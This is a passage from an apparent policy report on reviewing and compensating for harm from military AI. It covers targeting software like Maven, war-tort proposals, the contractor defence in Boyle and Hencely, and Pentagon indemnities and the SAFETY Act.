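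### Secrecy and the buyer's conflict of interest

The Pentagon cannot publish everything about a targeting system without helping enemies defeat it. Unlike most federal agencies, it does not have to publish a list of its AI uses. But officials can still review a system for the public's benefit without disclosing it. GAO's auditors, for example, used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to choose which Pentagon purchases to examine. Congress's defence committees can also receive secret reports.

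Secrecy makes it harder to know whether the reviewers are doing their job. Independent experts would have even less information about a classified drone than they have about Starship. The people most at risk from the drone might also be in another country, with no representative in Congress.

The conflict of interest is also greater at the Pentagon than at the FAA, which promotes launches but does not usually buy them. The Pentagon buys and uses military AI, and would also review it under all the congressional proposals. According to GAO, officials described even the Responsible AI division's task as speeding up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also reducing policy and regulatory barriers. The central AI office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering.

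An outside civilian regulator would avoid some of this conflict, but it would need classified access and military expertise, and commanders would be reluctant to let it stop a weapon in wartime. Launch licensing offers little precedent for this, because the FAA has no authority over launches the government carries out for itself. A stronger test office with a protected budget and a duty to report to Congress would be a smaller change. It would leave the final decision with the military but make it harder for officials to ignore a bad result.

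### Software that only recommends targets

A review limited to weapons could miss the AI that influences the most strikes. Maven does not fire missiles, so its maker can call it information software. A military lawyer might agree, although Boutin argues that the duty to review weapons can extend to such software.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warns that people cannot agree even on what the narrower term "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters because a small design change can determine whether a system falls under it. If the drone's maker added a button for a soldier to confirm each target, the drone could avoid the senior review under Directive 3000.09, even if the soldier had only two seconds to press it.

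Gillibrand's June bill addresses this by regulating software according to its purpose. It would require approval for any software that supports lethal targeting decisions, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets, even if the software is not a weapon. Goussac and Boulanin also define military AI by its role in operations, so their purchasing rules would cover Maven but not most office software.

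The drawback is that much software supports targeting in some way. A translation model might process an intercepted phone call that later helps an officer choose a target. If every such tool needed an under secretary's signature, approvals would pile up and officials might sign them without reading much. A review would have to focus on software whose output an officer is likely to act on directly, such as Maven's yellow boxes and ranked options for a strike.

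## The view that injured people should have a claim against the developer or the state

Approval before use may make a drone less likely to attack a farmer's tractor, but it doesn't compensate the farmer's family if one does. Some lawyers want the family to have a legal right to compensation, though they disagree about who should pay. Some would make the developer liable for defects in its product and require it to carry insurance, as a launch company does. Others would make the state pay whether or not anyone was at fault, as the Liability Convention requires when a satellite falls on another country.

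### What a civilian abroad can claim today

Suppose the drone was American and the farm was in a country where American forces were fighting. If the strike was unlawful, the United States might owe compensation to the farmer's government, not to the farmer, and that government may decide not to pursue the claim. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls this feature of the law of war "depersonalization". Human rights law and investment law, by contrast, let the injured party claim directly.

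The Foreign Claims Act of 1942 lets American military claims commissions pay people abroad for deaths, injuries and property damage caused by American forces, usually up to $100,000. Someone whose car is hit by an army truck can file a claim, for example. But the act excludes harm that results directly or indirectly from combat, so it does not cover the drone strike. It does cover some aircraft accidents and malfunctions on the way to or from a combat mission. If the drone had lost power on its way to the battlefield and fallen on the tractor, the family could probably have claimed. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) reports that commissions often find ways around some of the exclusions when they think a payment would serve American interests, but the family cannot require them to do so.

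The military can also make a voluntary condolence payment without admitting legal responsibility. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the usual maximum for a death was $2,500, though senior officers could approve more. Between 2001 and early 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in the two countries. In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) call the existing national systems, including the American one, "inconsistent, incomplete, and arbitrary".

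The family's main option would be to try to sue the contractor, because American law bars most suits against the government over harm abroad, and other countries' courts generally cannot judge American military acts. The best-known attempt is *Al Shimari v. CACI*, which three Iraqis brought in 2008 against a company that supplied interrogators to the American-run Abu Ghraib prison. In November 2024 a jury found that CACI had conspired in their torture and ill-treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, according to Just Security (2026).

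The men have not kept the award. They had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts for violations of international law. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, but in June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, which ended modern human rights claims under the statute (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*, 2026). The justices left open only claims like those recognised in the 18th century, for piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

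In *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected the plaintiffs' argument that CACI's conduct resembled piracy and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. That also ended CACI's claim for reimbursement of the award from the United States. On 30 November the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) by the Center for Constitutional Rights, whose lawyers represent them. They are unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court closed this legal route only five months earlier.

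The case concerned deliberate torture. Nobody meant to hurt the farmer, so his family would have had a weaker claim even before *Cisco*. In 2016 Crootof thought the Alien Tort Statute might already allow some suits over autonomous weapons, but that now looks very unlikely. Claims under an American state's ordinary tort law remain possible in principle, but military contractors have special immunities against them.

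### Why there may be nobody to convict

People often respond to a terrible mistake in war by demanding a prosecution. Crootof argues that with autonomous weapons there may be nobody to prosecute. Her argument has four steps:

1. Complex software will eventually do something that nobody expected. She relies on "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose many parts depend closely on one another.
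2. A war crime requires intent or recklessness, meaning that the person knew of a risk and accepted it. A soldier who sent the drone into a crowded city, knowing that it confused tractors with tanks, could be guilty. A soldier who launched a well-tested drone over open desert would not be, and neither would a programmer who made an honest mistake.
3. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, but only if the subordinate committed one. A drone has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime.
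4. Courts could start convicting people for ordinary carelessness, but Crootof thinks this would punish people who are not morally guilty and weaken an already fragile system of international criminal law.

Crootof concludes that the law should separate compensation from blame. In a criminal case, a court decides whether somebody deserves punishment. Tort law, which covers civil claims for injury, lets courts consider who should pay for the harm caused by a useful but dangerous activity. She compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many strangers without anyone intending it and led courts to develop modern tort law.

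Crootof's main example of payment without blame is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children. By her account, the ship's Aegis combat system labelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting that it was no threat. The Navy's investigation attributed the error to the crew. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. That is more than $200,000 for each person killed, or over 80 times the usual condolence payment in Iraq. Unlike most bereaved families, these families had a government that took their case to the International Court of Justice.

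The problem is older than AI. In 1999 a NATO pilot attacking a railway bridge in Yugoslavia hit a passenger train twice. A committee advising the war crimes prosecutor decided that the mistake did not justify a criminal investigation. Autonomous weapons may make such cases more common, but a rule that covered only those weapons would leave many families in similar cases without a claim.

### A claim against the developer

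The legal blog Rethinking SLIC considers whether a weapon's programmer or manufacturer could be liable under tort law, which does not require a guilty mind. In the United States, a bystander injured by a defective product can sue its maker without having bought it, often without proving that the maker was careless. The argument for holding the drone's developer liable is that it chose the training data, ran the tests and can correct the software. If the developer has to pay for harm caused by defects, it has a reason to find them before a sale. It can also include the expected cost in its price, so the military would pay more for drones that are more likely to hit tractors.

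The claim is weakest on whether the drone was defective. If the Army accepted a drone that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one once in every thousand encounters, and the farmer was that one case, the drone performed as promised. His family would probably have to show that a reasonable design would have made fewer errors, or that the company had failed to warn the Army that the drone could misidentify tractors. They would need an expert and test records, which both the company and the Pentagon would want to keep secret. The government contractor defence might also defeat the claim if the Pentagon had approved the design.

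It may also be unclear which company to sue. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) describes how contractors build and maintain drones, help with take-off and landing, and analyse the video. At the time, each 24-hour Predator or Reaper patrol needed up to 350 people, many of them contractors. A targeting error could come from the recognition software, a badly maintained camera or an analyst's mistaken comment.

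The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, will make it easier for people harmed by software to claim compensation. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the directive as part of a wider shift towards stricter liability for AI. A separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people suing for carelessness, never became law.

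The EU's product liability directive has no general exception for military products, whereas its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. A French farmer injured when an army tested a drone bought in Europe might therefore have a claim against the drone's maker. The directive would not cover a drone that an American company sold only to the Pentagon, because it would not have reached the EU market. Even when the directive applies, a maker can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is a promising defence for makers of unpredictable software.

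No court has yet applied the directive to a weapon. Its test is whether a product offers the safety that a person is entitled to expect. A farmer can reasonably expect a drone not to mistake his tractor for a tank, although it is strange to apply this test to a product designed to kill.

### Compulsory insurance with the state behind it

A right to sue a small drone company is worth little if the company goes bankrupt. Supporters of developer liability therefore want companies to carry insurance. Tran argues that insurance can get money to victims without first settling which firm in a long supply chain was to blame. For the largest losses, her model is nuclear power, where operators insure themselves and the state may act as insurer of last resort. She also considers compensation funds that pool contributions, but deliberately does not propose a particular institution.

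The launch scheme is a possible model for weapons. Suppose a faulty update makes a hundred drones attack farm vehicles in one afternoon, and the victims' valid claims come to $400 million. If the law had required the developer to carry $100 million of insurance, the insurer would pay that amount and the government would pay the other $300 million. A launch accident usually involves one rocket, whereas a software flaw can affect every drone that runs it. The state's share could therefore matter more for military AI than it has for launches, if insurers would cover weapons used in war at all.

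Tran asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, may not benefit the public. The question is easier to answer for weapons, because the state orders them for its own use.

Military contracting already has a similar arrangement for contractors' own staff. Contractors must insure employees overseas against injury at work, and under the War Hazards Compensation Act the government reimburses the benefits if a hazard of war caused the injury (*20 C.F.R. Part 61*, 1988). The law firm MWL Law says the reimbursement can reach 100%, including expenses. A technician who services the drone at an American base therefore has a right to compensation if enemy fire injures him, but the arrangement doesn't cover the farmer if the drone kills him.

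### A claim against the state without proof of fault

Crootof would make the state responsible instead of the developer. In her 2016 article, she defines a "war tort" as a serious violation of the laws of war for which a state must pay, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. She chooses the state because it decides which weapons to buy and where to use them, and because it can afford to pay.

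She also wants liability to be strict for autonomous weapons, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. When software behaves unpredictably, it may be nearly impossible to show who was careless. Strict liability also gives a state a reason to use such weapons less often, because each extra flight adds to the compensation it can expect to pay. Under a rule based on carelessness, an army that follows every precaution owes nothing for its accidents, however many drones it launches. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

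The 2016 proposal applies only to violations. If Pacholska is right that an honest targeting mistake does not break the law, the farmer's family might still get nothing. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, a later article with the same main title, proposes requiring states to pay for civilian harm caused by acts of war, whether lawful or unlawful. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, compares the institutions that could handle the claims, including tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and national courts.

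Mauri (2024), in "Killer Pays", a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, proposes a narrower rule. He divides wrong strikes by autonomous weapons according to what the state did:

- **The state meant to hit a forbidden target.** Existing law makes it responsible.
- **The state was careless.** It should have foreseen a malfunction, for example, or tested the weapon better. Existing law again makes it responsible.
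- **The state took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still chose wrongly.** Mauri calls this a "false positive". No rule has been broken, so the state owes nothing.

Courts could fill the gap by interpreting states' existing duties more strictly. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights held Finland responsible after a gunman killed ten people at a school, although the authorities had no reason to know of an immediate danger. Mauri doubts that this approach is enough, because it would stretch the law and would not apply to the United States, Israel, China or Russia, which he says do not accept the authority of any such court.

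He prefers a treaty modelled on the Liability Convention's rule for damage on the ground. He thinks civilians near an army's targets are in much the same position as people under a falling satellite. His treaty would make the state compensate the victims of false positives. The name "killer pays" echoes the environmental principle that the polluter pays. Unlike the Liability Convention, the treaty would let victims bring claims themselves, perhaps before a special commission.

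These payments would not release a state from its duty to test. If it skipped proper tests, it would have broken the law under the ordinary rules on fault. Mauri's broader aim is to answer people who want to ban autonomous weapons because nobody would be responsible for the weapons' mistakes. He accepts that there may be other reasons for a ban, such as human dignity.

Donilon and colleagues propose extending the kind of protection in the scheme for injured contractors to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations, whether or not the weapon used AI.

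### The drone and the targeting platform

The proposals would treat the drone and Maven quite differently.

| Proposal | The drone attacks the tractor | Maven marks the tractor and an officer approves the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Developer liable for defects | The company or its insurer pays if the family proves a defect | Palantir can also argue that the officer's decision caused the death |
| Mauri's treaty | The state pays | Probably no payment without fault, because a person chose the target |
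| Crootof's 2022 proposal, or that of Donilon and colleagues | The state pays | The state pays |

A rule limited to autonomous weapons would also not have covered Iran Air Flight 655, because the crew of the *Vincennes* approved the shot. An army could avoid both such a rule and the Pentagon's senior review by adding a confirmation button to its drones. The broader proposals avoid both problems, because the family need only show that a military operation killed the farmer.

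### Harm that the law allows

Critics say a state should not have to pay for civilian deaths that the laws of war allow. Abraham (2023), in *Frameworks for Accountability*, argues that Crootof's plan follows domestic tort law too closely and blurs the line between harms the law permits and wrongs it forbids. He would require compensation only when a state breaks the law of war, and would give the international claim to the victim's state. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate*, warns that near-strict liability would probably disturb the balance between military needs and civilian protection underlying the laws of war.

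Abraham's later book, *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024), argues that civilians should be able to sue governments under ordinary tort law in national courts, and that the policy reasons for governments' near-blanket immunity there are weak.

On the question of permission, Crootof and Donilon's group argue persuasively that paying the farmer's family need not make the strike a crime. Workers' compensation pays injured employees without implying that the employer broke the law, and the Liability Convention likewise provides compensation for damage caused by lawful launches.

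Ronen's concern about how armies would behave is harder to dismiss. If a state had to pay only for mistakes by autonomous weapons, its army might switch to older weapons that killed more civilians but created no claims. A rule covering all weapons would remove that incentive but cost much more.

### Proving a claim and paying for thousands

The farmer's family will probably never know what software was on the drone. They may not even know whether a person or a machine chose the target. This is a serious obstacle to a claim against a developer, and also to a claim under Mauri's treaty, because the treaty covers only certain weapons. A general claim against the state is much easier, though if several armies were fighting nearby, the family would still have to show whose drone it was.

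International courts have some experience deciding claims on poor evidence. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ruled on the compensation Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its conduct in the Congo war. For injuries in the territory Uganda had occupied, the court put most of the burden of proof on Uganda. It also held that it could award a single sum for mass injuries without calculating each loss. Abraham finds the court's approach too vague, but the ruling shows that a claims body would not have to hold a full trial for every victim.

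The number of claims could still be very large. Donilon and colleagues report that over 400,000 civilians died as a direct result of the wars that the United States and its allies fought after September 2001. Payments for those deaths would have cost about $1 billion at $2,500 each, or $80 billion at $200,000 each, which is roughly the level of the airliner settlement. The higher total is under 1% of American defence spending in the two decades after 2001. American forces did not cause all of these deaths, so a scheme covering only their own strikes would have cost less. Paying for injuries and destroyed homes would have cost more.

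A scheme limited to mistaken strikes would be far cheaper. Suppose an army hits 1,000 targets in a day, and ten of the strikes are mistakes that each kill a family of four. At $200,000 per person, the army would owe $8 million, far less than the missiles cost. Nobody outside the military knows the real error rate, so the total could be very different.

### Whether states would agree

Mauri admits that states would find it hard to sign his treaty, and that those likely to use autonomous weapons first might stay out. The Liability Convention is only a partly encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict liability for satellites, but they expected very few satellites to hurt anyone, whereas an army expects its weapons to kill people.

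Crootof is more hopeful. She thinks states resist being accused of a crime more than they resist the cost, and points to the $61.8 million for the airliner and the many voluntary payments since. These payments are good evidence that the United States will sometimes pay, but weaker evidence that it would accept a duty to pay, because a voluntary system lets it choose the recipients and the amounts. Many powerful states also avoid binding international courts. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them.

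A country could act without a treaty. Congress could remove the combat exclusion from the Foreign Claims Act, or extend the contractors' war hazards scheme to civilians, as Donilon and colleagues suggest. Either change would cover only harm done by American forces, and a later Congress could reverse it.

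## The view that the state as buyer should carry the liability

Many defence suppliers, and several Supreme Court justices, would say that when a military drone hurts someone, the military is to blame rather than the maker, because the military decides what the drone must do, accepts the finished product and chooses where to use it. On their view, a company that built what the military ordered should owe nothing to the people the product hurts. American courts have accepted much of this argument, but they have usually not made the state pay instead.

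### The argument for protecting suppliers

Military designs trade safety against effectiveness. If a drone attacks only when its software is 99% sure that a target is a tank, it will hit fewer tractors by mistake, but more tanks will escape. Supporters of shielding contractors from lawsuits want the military to strike this balance, because a jury would hear from the family of a farmer killed by mistake but not from the soldiers whom an escaped tank might have killed.

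Supporters of this view also argue that lawsuits against suppliers would cost the government money. In the leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that a company facing claims over a design the government chose will either refuse to build it or raise its price. Taxpayers would then pay for the claims indirectly, even though the government has kept its own immunity from them.

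### The helicopter hatch

David Boyle, a Marine Corps helicopter copilot, drowned in April 1983 after his helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast during a training exercise. He survived the impact but could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies. The father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, which let water pressure hold it shut, and because other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000. An appeals court overturned the award, partly because it thought Sikorsky had a defence as a military contractor.

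The Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that such a defence exists. State law normally determines when an injured person can sue a manufacturer. But the majority held that buying military equipment is a special federal concern, so federal policy overrides state law when the two significantly conflict.

The majority based that conflict on the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that lets people sue the government for its employees' carelessness. The act makes an exception for "discretionary" functions, which involve policy judgements. The majority held that choosing a military design is one of them, so nobody can sue the government over that choice. A suit against the manufacturer would still put the choice before a jury.

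Under the resulting government contractor defence, a supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

1. the government approved "reasonably precise specifications";
2. the finished product matched them; and
3. the company told officials about any dangers that it knew of and they did not.

The first two conditions limit the defence to features that a government official considered. Without the third, a company could protect itself by keeping quiet about a danger. The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could have found for Boyle's father under this test.

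The Supreme Court gave two examples of purchases that the defence would not normally cover. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can meet the contract and also add a safety feature that state law requires. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open.

The defence applies to claims by outsiders as well as soldiers. The majority thought that civilians should not be able to sue the maker of a fighter plane over needlessly loud engines. It also rejected a stricter test, under which a company that played a large part in the design would have had to warn the government of the risks and tell it about alternatives, because it thought this would discourage companies from helping with designs. Rejecting that test matters for AI because the supplier usually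 does most of the design work.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, warned that approval might be no more than "a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice the defect. He said the defence would have applied even if the helicopter had crashed on the beach and killed children. Congress had considered several bills to protect contractors, and he accused the majority of creating a protection that Congress had declined to enact. That November, Congress did protect launch companies, through the launch amendments.

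### Authorised work and combat

An older rule protects contractors who carry out work exactly as the government authorised it. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away 95 acres of private land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable for doing the government's work, provided that the government had validly authorised the project. As Brennan pointed out in *Boyle*, the landowners could seek compensation from the government instead, because the Constitution requires it to pay for property it takes.

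The Federal Tort Claims Act also preserves the government's immunity from claims arising from the armed forces' "combatant activities" in wartime. The act does not extend this exception to contractors, but some appeals courts did. A court in Washington did so in *Saleh v. Titan* in 2009, and the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, followed in 2014. People could not sue a company for its part in combat activities if the military had integrated it into those activities and kept command over them. The Fourth Circuit applied this rule even to a company that had allegedly disobeyed the military's instructions.

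That would have been very broad protection for an AI supplier whose engineers work beside a targeting team.

### Hencely v. Fluor

On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the Fourth Circuit's rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. The case arose from a suicide bombing in November 2016 at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked there for a subcontractor of the logistics company Fluor. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, Nayeb set off his vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, who was left permanently disabled.

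The Army had required its contractors to hire Afghans and had cleared Nayeb for the job despite knowing of his past links to the Taliban. But Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's supervisors had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need for his work, and he used them to build the bomb on the base. On the day of the attack, the supervisors failed to notice for nearly an hour that he was missing.

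Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that federal law does not block a claim over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. Even in combat, a contractor is protected only for conduct that a court can fairly treat as the military's own decision. The majority noted that the Pentagon had warned service contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's immunity to protect them from claims over their own actions.

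The ruling leaves *Boyle* in place for approved designs, but a contractor can no longer escape a claim just because the injury happened in a war zone. One lawyer said in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* that companies would now have to show a close link between the conduct at issue and a specific federal policy. Hencely has not yet won any money, because the justices only allowed his case to continue.

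AI suppliers often provide services as well as products, so the change could affect them. Suppose a contract requires a company's engineers to run tests before they install an update at a military headquarters. If they skip the tests and the software then marks the farmer's tractor as a missile launcher, the company would find it hard to argue that the military had authorised the omission.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war only to the federal government, so state tort law should not interfere with that power. He expected Fluor to blame the Army for clearing Nayeb. A jury might then have to judge a wartime policy, with commanders testifying and lawyers demanding secret documents.

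Alito also pointed out that Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the Army was partly at fault, because nobody can sue the Army. Similarly, if a court found a careless officer 80% responsible for a strike and an AI company's software 20% responsible, the company might still owe the full amount in a state where one party at fault can be made to pay for all the harm. This seems unfair to the supplier, but the unfairness comes from the government's immunity, so a law that made the government pay its own share would also solve the problem.

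The ruling does not seem to have deterred AI companies, since the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements with eight of them only weeks later. But the companies may have negotiated the terms before the ruling or obtained protections that the Pentagon has not published, so the agreements are only weak evidence that they would work without protections.

### A drone built to a military specification

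Suppose the Army writes a detailed specification for the drone that hit the tractor. The drone must attack when its software is at least 90% confident that it sees an armoured vehicle, and it may mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. Army engineers review and approve the design and the test results. The farmer's family argues that the 90% threshold was too low.

The contractor defence would probably succeed. The Army chose the figure, knowing that a higher one would let more tanks escape. If the drone met the specification and the company had disclosed the dangers it knew about, this claim would closely resemble the one over the helicopter hatch.

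The family might have a stronger claim if it argued that the company used too few pictures of tractors to train the software. If the specification did not mention training data, the case would be closer to the air conditioner case, because the company could have used more pictures and still given the Army what it ordered.

The family could also try to show that the drones did not conform to the specification. The death itself would not prove this, since the Army accepted a small error rate. Records showing five mistakes in 1,000 encounters with civilian vehicles would be stronger evidence, because drones that met the limit would make that many mistakes by chance less than 1% of the time. But the records would be hard to get, because the Army and the company hold them. It would be simpler to defeat the defence if this particular drone had left the factory with a cracked lens, since the Army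 never approved that defect.

The company would also lose the defence if it knew from its own tests that dust made tractors look like tanks and did not tell the Army. But a supplier has to disclose only the dangers it knows about, so a company that had never tested the drone in dust would have nothing to disclose.

Machine learning makes the first condition harder to apply because, unlike a hatch, the patterns a trained model uses to distinguish a tank from a tractor don't appear on an engineer's drawing. The company would argue that the Army approved those patterns when it approved the test results, while the family would argue that no official had considered the feature that killed the farmer. *Boyle* supports both arguments to some extent, since it requires "reasonably precise" specifications but also limits the test to features an official considered.

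### A language model bought ready-made

Suppose the Army buys a general-purpose language model that the developer also sells to businesses, and analysts use it to summarise intelligence reports. In one summary, the model adds a false claim that militants have been moving rockets on the farmer's tractor, and an officer who trusts the summary orders a strike.

The developer's defence looks weak because the Army in effect bought a standard product. No official specified how the developer should train the model or how often it could produce made-up information. The defence would be stronger if the Army had paid for a custom version, set limits on its errors and tested it against those limits.

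Updates cause another problem. If the Army approved the version it received in March and the developer replaced it in June, the developer would have to show that the Army's specification also covered the new version. The specification might cover both versions if it set minimum test results, but it would not if it only named the March version.

The Army could protect its supplier from liability by testing and approving each update. Supporters of licensing also want this, for the sake of civilians. But the 30-day target in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy leaves little time for it. If officials approve models in a hurry and without precise requirements, they may weaken their suppliers' legal defence.

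The duty to warn should be easier to meet. Everyone who buys a language model should know that its output sometimes includes made-up facts, so the developer would mainly have to disclose less obvious faults found in its own tests.

Even without the contractor defence, the developer could argue that the officer caused the death by failing to check the summary. It could also argue that the family was really challenging the military's decision to strike, which *Hencely* might still protect. The family would answer that it was challenging the software. A court might need classified evidence to settle this dispute, and the government could try to withhold that evidence as a state secret. A family abroad would face further obstacles.

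### Government promises to pay

The contractor defence defeats a claim, while an indemnity leaves the claim in place and makes the government pay it. The Pentagon can grant indemnities under two laws. By contrast, the SAFETY Act, which protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology, limits what a company owes without making the government pay.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, gives the Pentagon the broader of its two powers to indemnify contractors. The law and the executive order that applies it, both printed in the U.S. Code's *National Defense Contracts*, allow indemnities for risks that a contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The government can cover outsiders' claims and damage to its own or the contractor's property, even if the contractor was careless.

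Under *Extraordinary Contractual Actions*, a part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the standard rules for government purchases), only the head of the agency or military department can approve such an indemnity. The indemnity can exceed the money Congress has provided, and the usual duty to notify Congress of commitments above $150 million does not apply. The rules also forbid using the law in a way that encourages carelessness.

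The official may, but need not, require the company to carry insurance. The standard contract term, the FAR's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), sets no ceiling on what the government may owe. The government pays only losses that insurance does not cover, and only if the agency head finds the amount "just and reasonable". The government can pay injured people directly.

The defence term is more generous than the launch scheme when a company's senior managers commit wilful misconduct. The launch scheme never covers wilful misconduct. The defence term stops covering the company's own property and claims by the government, but it still covers claims by outsiders. This helps victims, although it also protects the company despite its managers' misconduct.

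Under the FAR's *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks*, officials must confirm before approval that the work could expose the company to more liability than it can reasonably insure and that the company is following government safety requirements. The promise therefore comes with a limited safety check, but an AI supplier could pass it very easily because the Pentagon has no common limit on errors by military AI.

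The Pentagon's other power, Section 3861 of Title 10 in the U.S. Code's *Research and development contracts*, lets the head of a military department indemnify a contractor for unusually hazardous research or development. It covers outsiders' claims and damage to the contractor's own property, as long as the loss arises directly from the work and insurance does not cover it. It does not set a ceiling or require insurance. Payments can come from the contract's funds, other research money or a special appropriation, so the available money may limit them in practice.

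Section 3861 would suit testing an experimental drone better than using one in battle. It may not apply to the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, because a central Pentagon office made them and the section refers to contracts of "a military department", meaning the Army, Navy or Air Force. Where a contract combines research with other work, the Pentagon uses Public Law 85-804 only for the part that Section 3861 cannot cover, according to *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work* in the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the purchasing rules.

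### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to encourage companies to sell technology that prevents or limits terrorism. Under the act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the secretary of homeland security decides which products qualify. The seller of a qualifying product must carry insurance, but no more than it can buy without unreasonably raising the product's price, and it never owes more than that required coverage. The seller's suppliers and customers must sign cross-waivers, as participants in a launch do.

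Suppose a company's AI system protects a stadium from drones. During a terrorist attack, it shoots down a news helicopter by mistake, and the victims' losses come to $300 million. If the secretary has approved the system and required $100 million of insurance, the victims can collect at most $100 million from the company. In a launch accident with the same figures, the government could pay the other $200 million.

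A company can get further protection if the department reviews the product's design and finds that it is safe and works as intended. Courts must then presume that the contractor defence applies, unless the company committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the department. As with a launch licence, the company must first submit its safety analysis to the government, but here approval also gives it near-immunity.

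The SAFETY Act covers only claims arising from terrorism, which must normally cause harm in the United States, so it would not apply to an ordinary American strike on a farm abroad. Defence officials generally cannot use Public Law 85-804 for a product that could qualify under the SAFETY Act, unless the defence secretary finds that doing so is necessary for military or intelligence work.

### How the protections compare

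| Arrangement | Who decides | What it covers | Ceiling | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA launch scheme | The law covers licensed launches; Congress votes on the money | Outsiders' successful claims above the insurance | Government share of about $4 billion | Required, up to the MPL |
| NASA launch contracts | NASA; Congress must provide the money | Outsiders' successful claims from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks | As for the FAA scheme | Required, up to the MPL |
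| Public Law 85-804 | Head of the agency or military department | Uninsured claims and property losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks | None stated | If the official requires it |
| Section 3861 | Head of the military department | Uninsured claims and the contractor's property losses from hazardous research | None stated | Not required by the section |
| SAFETY Act | Secretary of homeland security | Claims against the seller after terrorism; no government payment | Seller owes no more than its required insurance | Required |

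In the earlier example of a faulty drone update, the victims had valid claims of $400 million and the developer had $100 million of insurance. If a Public Law 85-804 indemnity covered the risk, the government would owe the other $300 million. A launch company would have to wait for Congress to vote on the same sum. But if a court accepted the contractor defence, neither the insurer nor the government would have to pay the victims, because an indemnity applies only when the company is liable.

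The Pentagon's indemnities are therefore more secure for a company than the launch promise, but less predictable before a contract is signed, because an official decides whether to grant one. A GAO review of these indemnities found that officials did not consistently use the resources available to evaluate requests. It also found that contractors obtained limited and varied cover from several insurers, which gives some support to the claim that suppliers cannot insure every military risk themselves.

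### AI companies with protection

The AI companies known to have one of these protections work in civilian security. Evolv has SAFETY Act approval for its AI scanners, which check people and bags for weapons, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express*. ZeroEyes has approval for its software, which checks camera footage for guns, and its customers share the protection until mid-2029, according to Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act Designation*. Neither product is a weapon. Other recent approvals on the DHS's *Approved Technologies* page include an anthrax detector for mailrooms and the security programme at a Tampa football stadium.

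No developer of military AI is publicly known to have sought or received an indemnity under either of the Pentagon's two powers, though an undisclosed one may exist. The executive order implementing Public Law 85-804 requires the Pentagon to report its use of the law to Congress each year and to name the contractor if the potential cost exceeds $50,000, but the Pentagon can omit details that would harm national security. The AI contracts released in September 2026 are also heavily redacted.

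### When nobody has to pay

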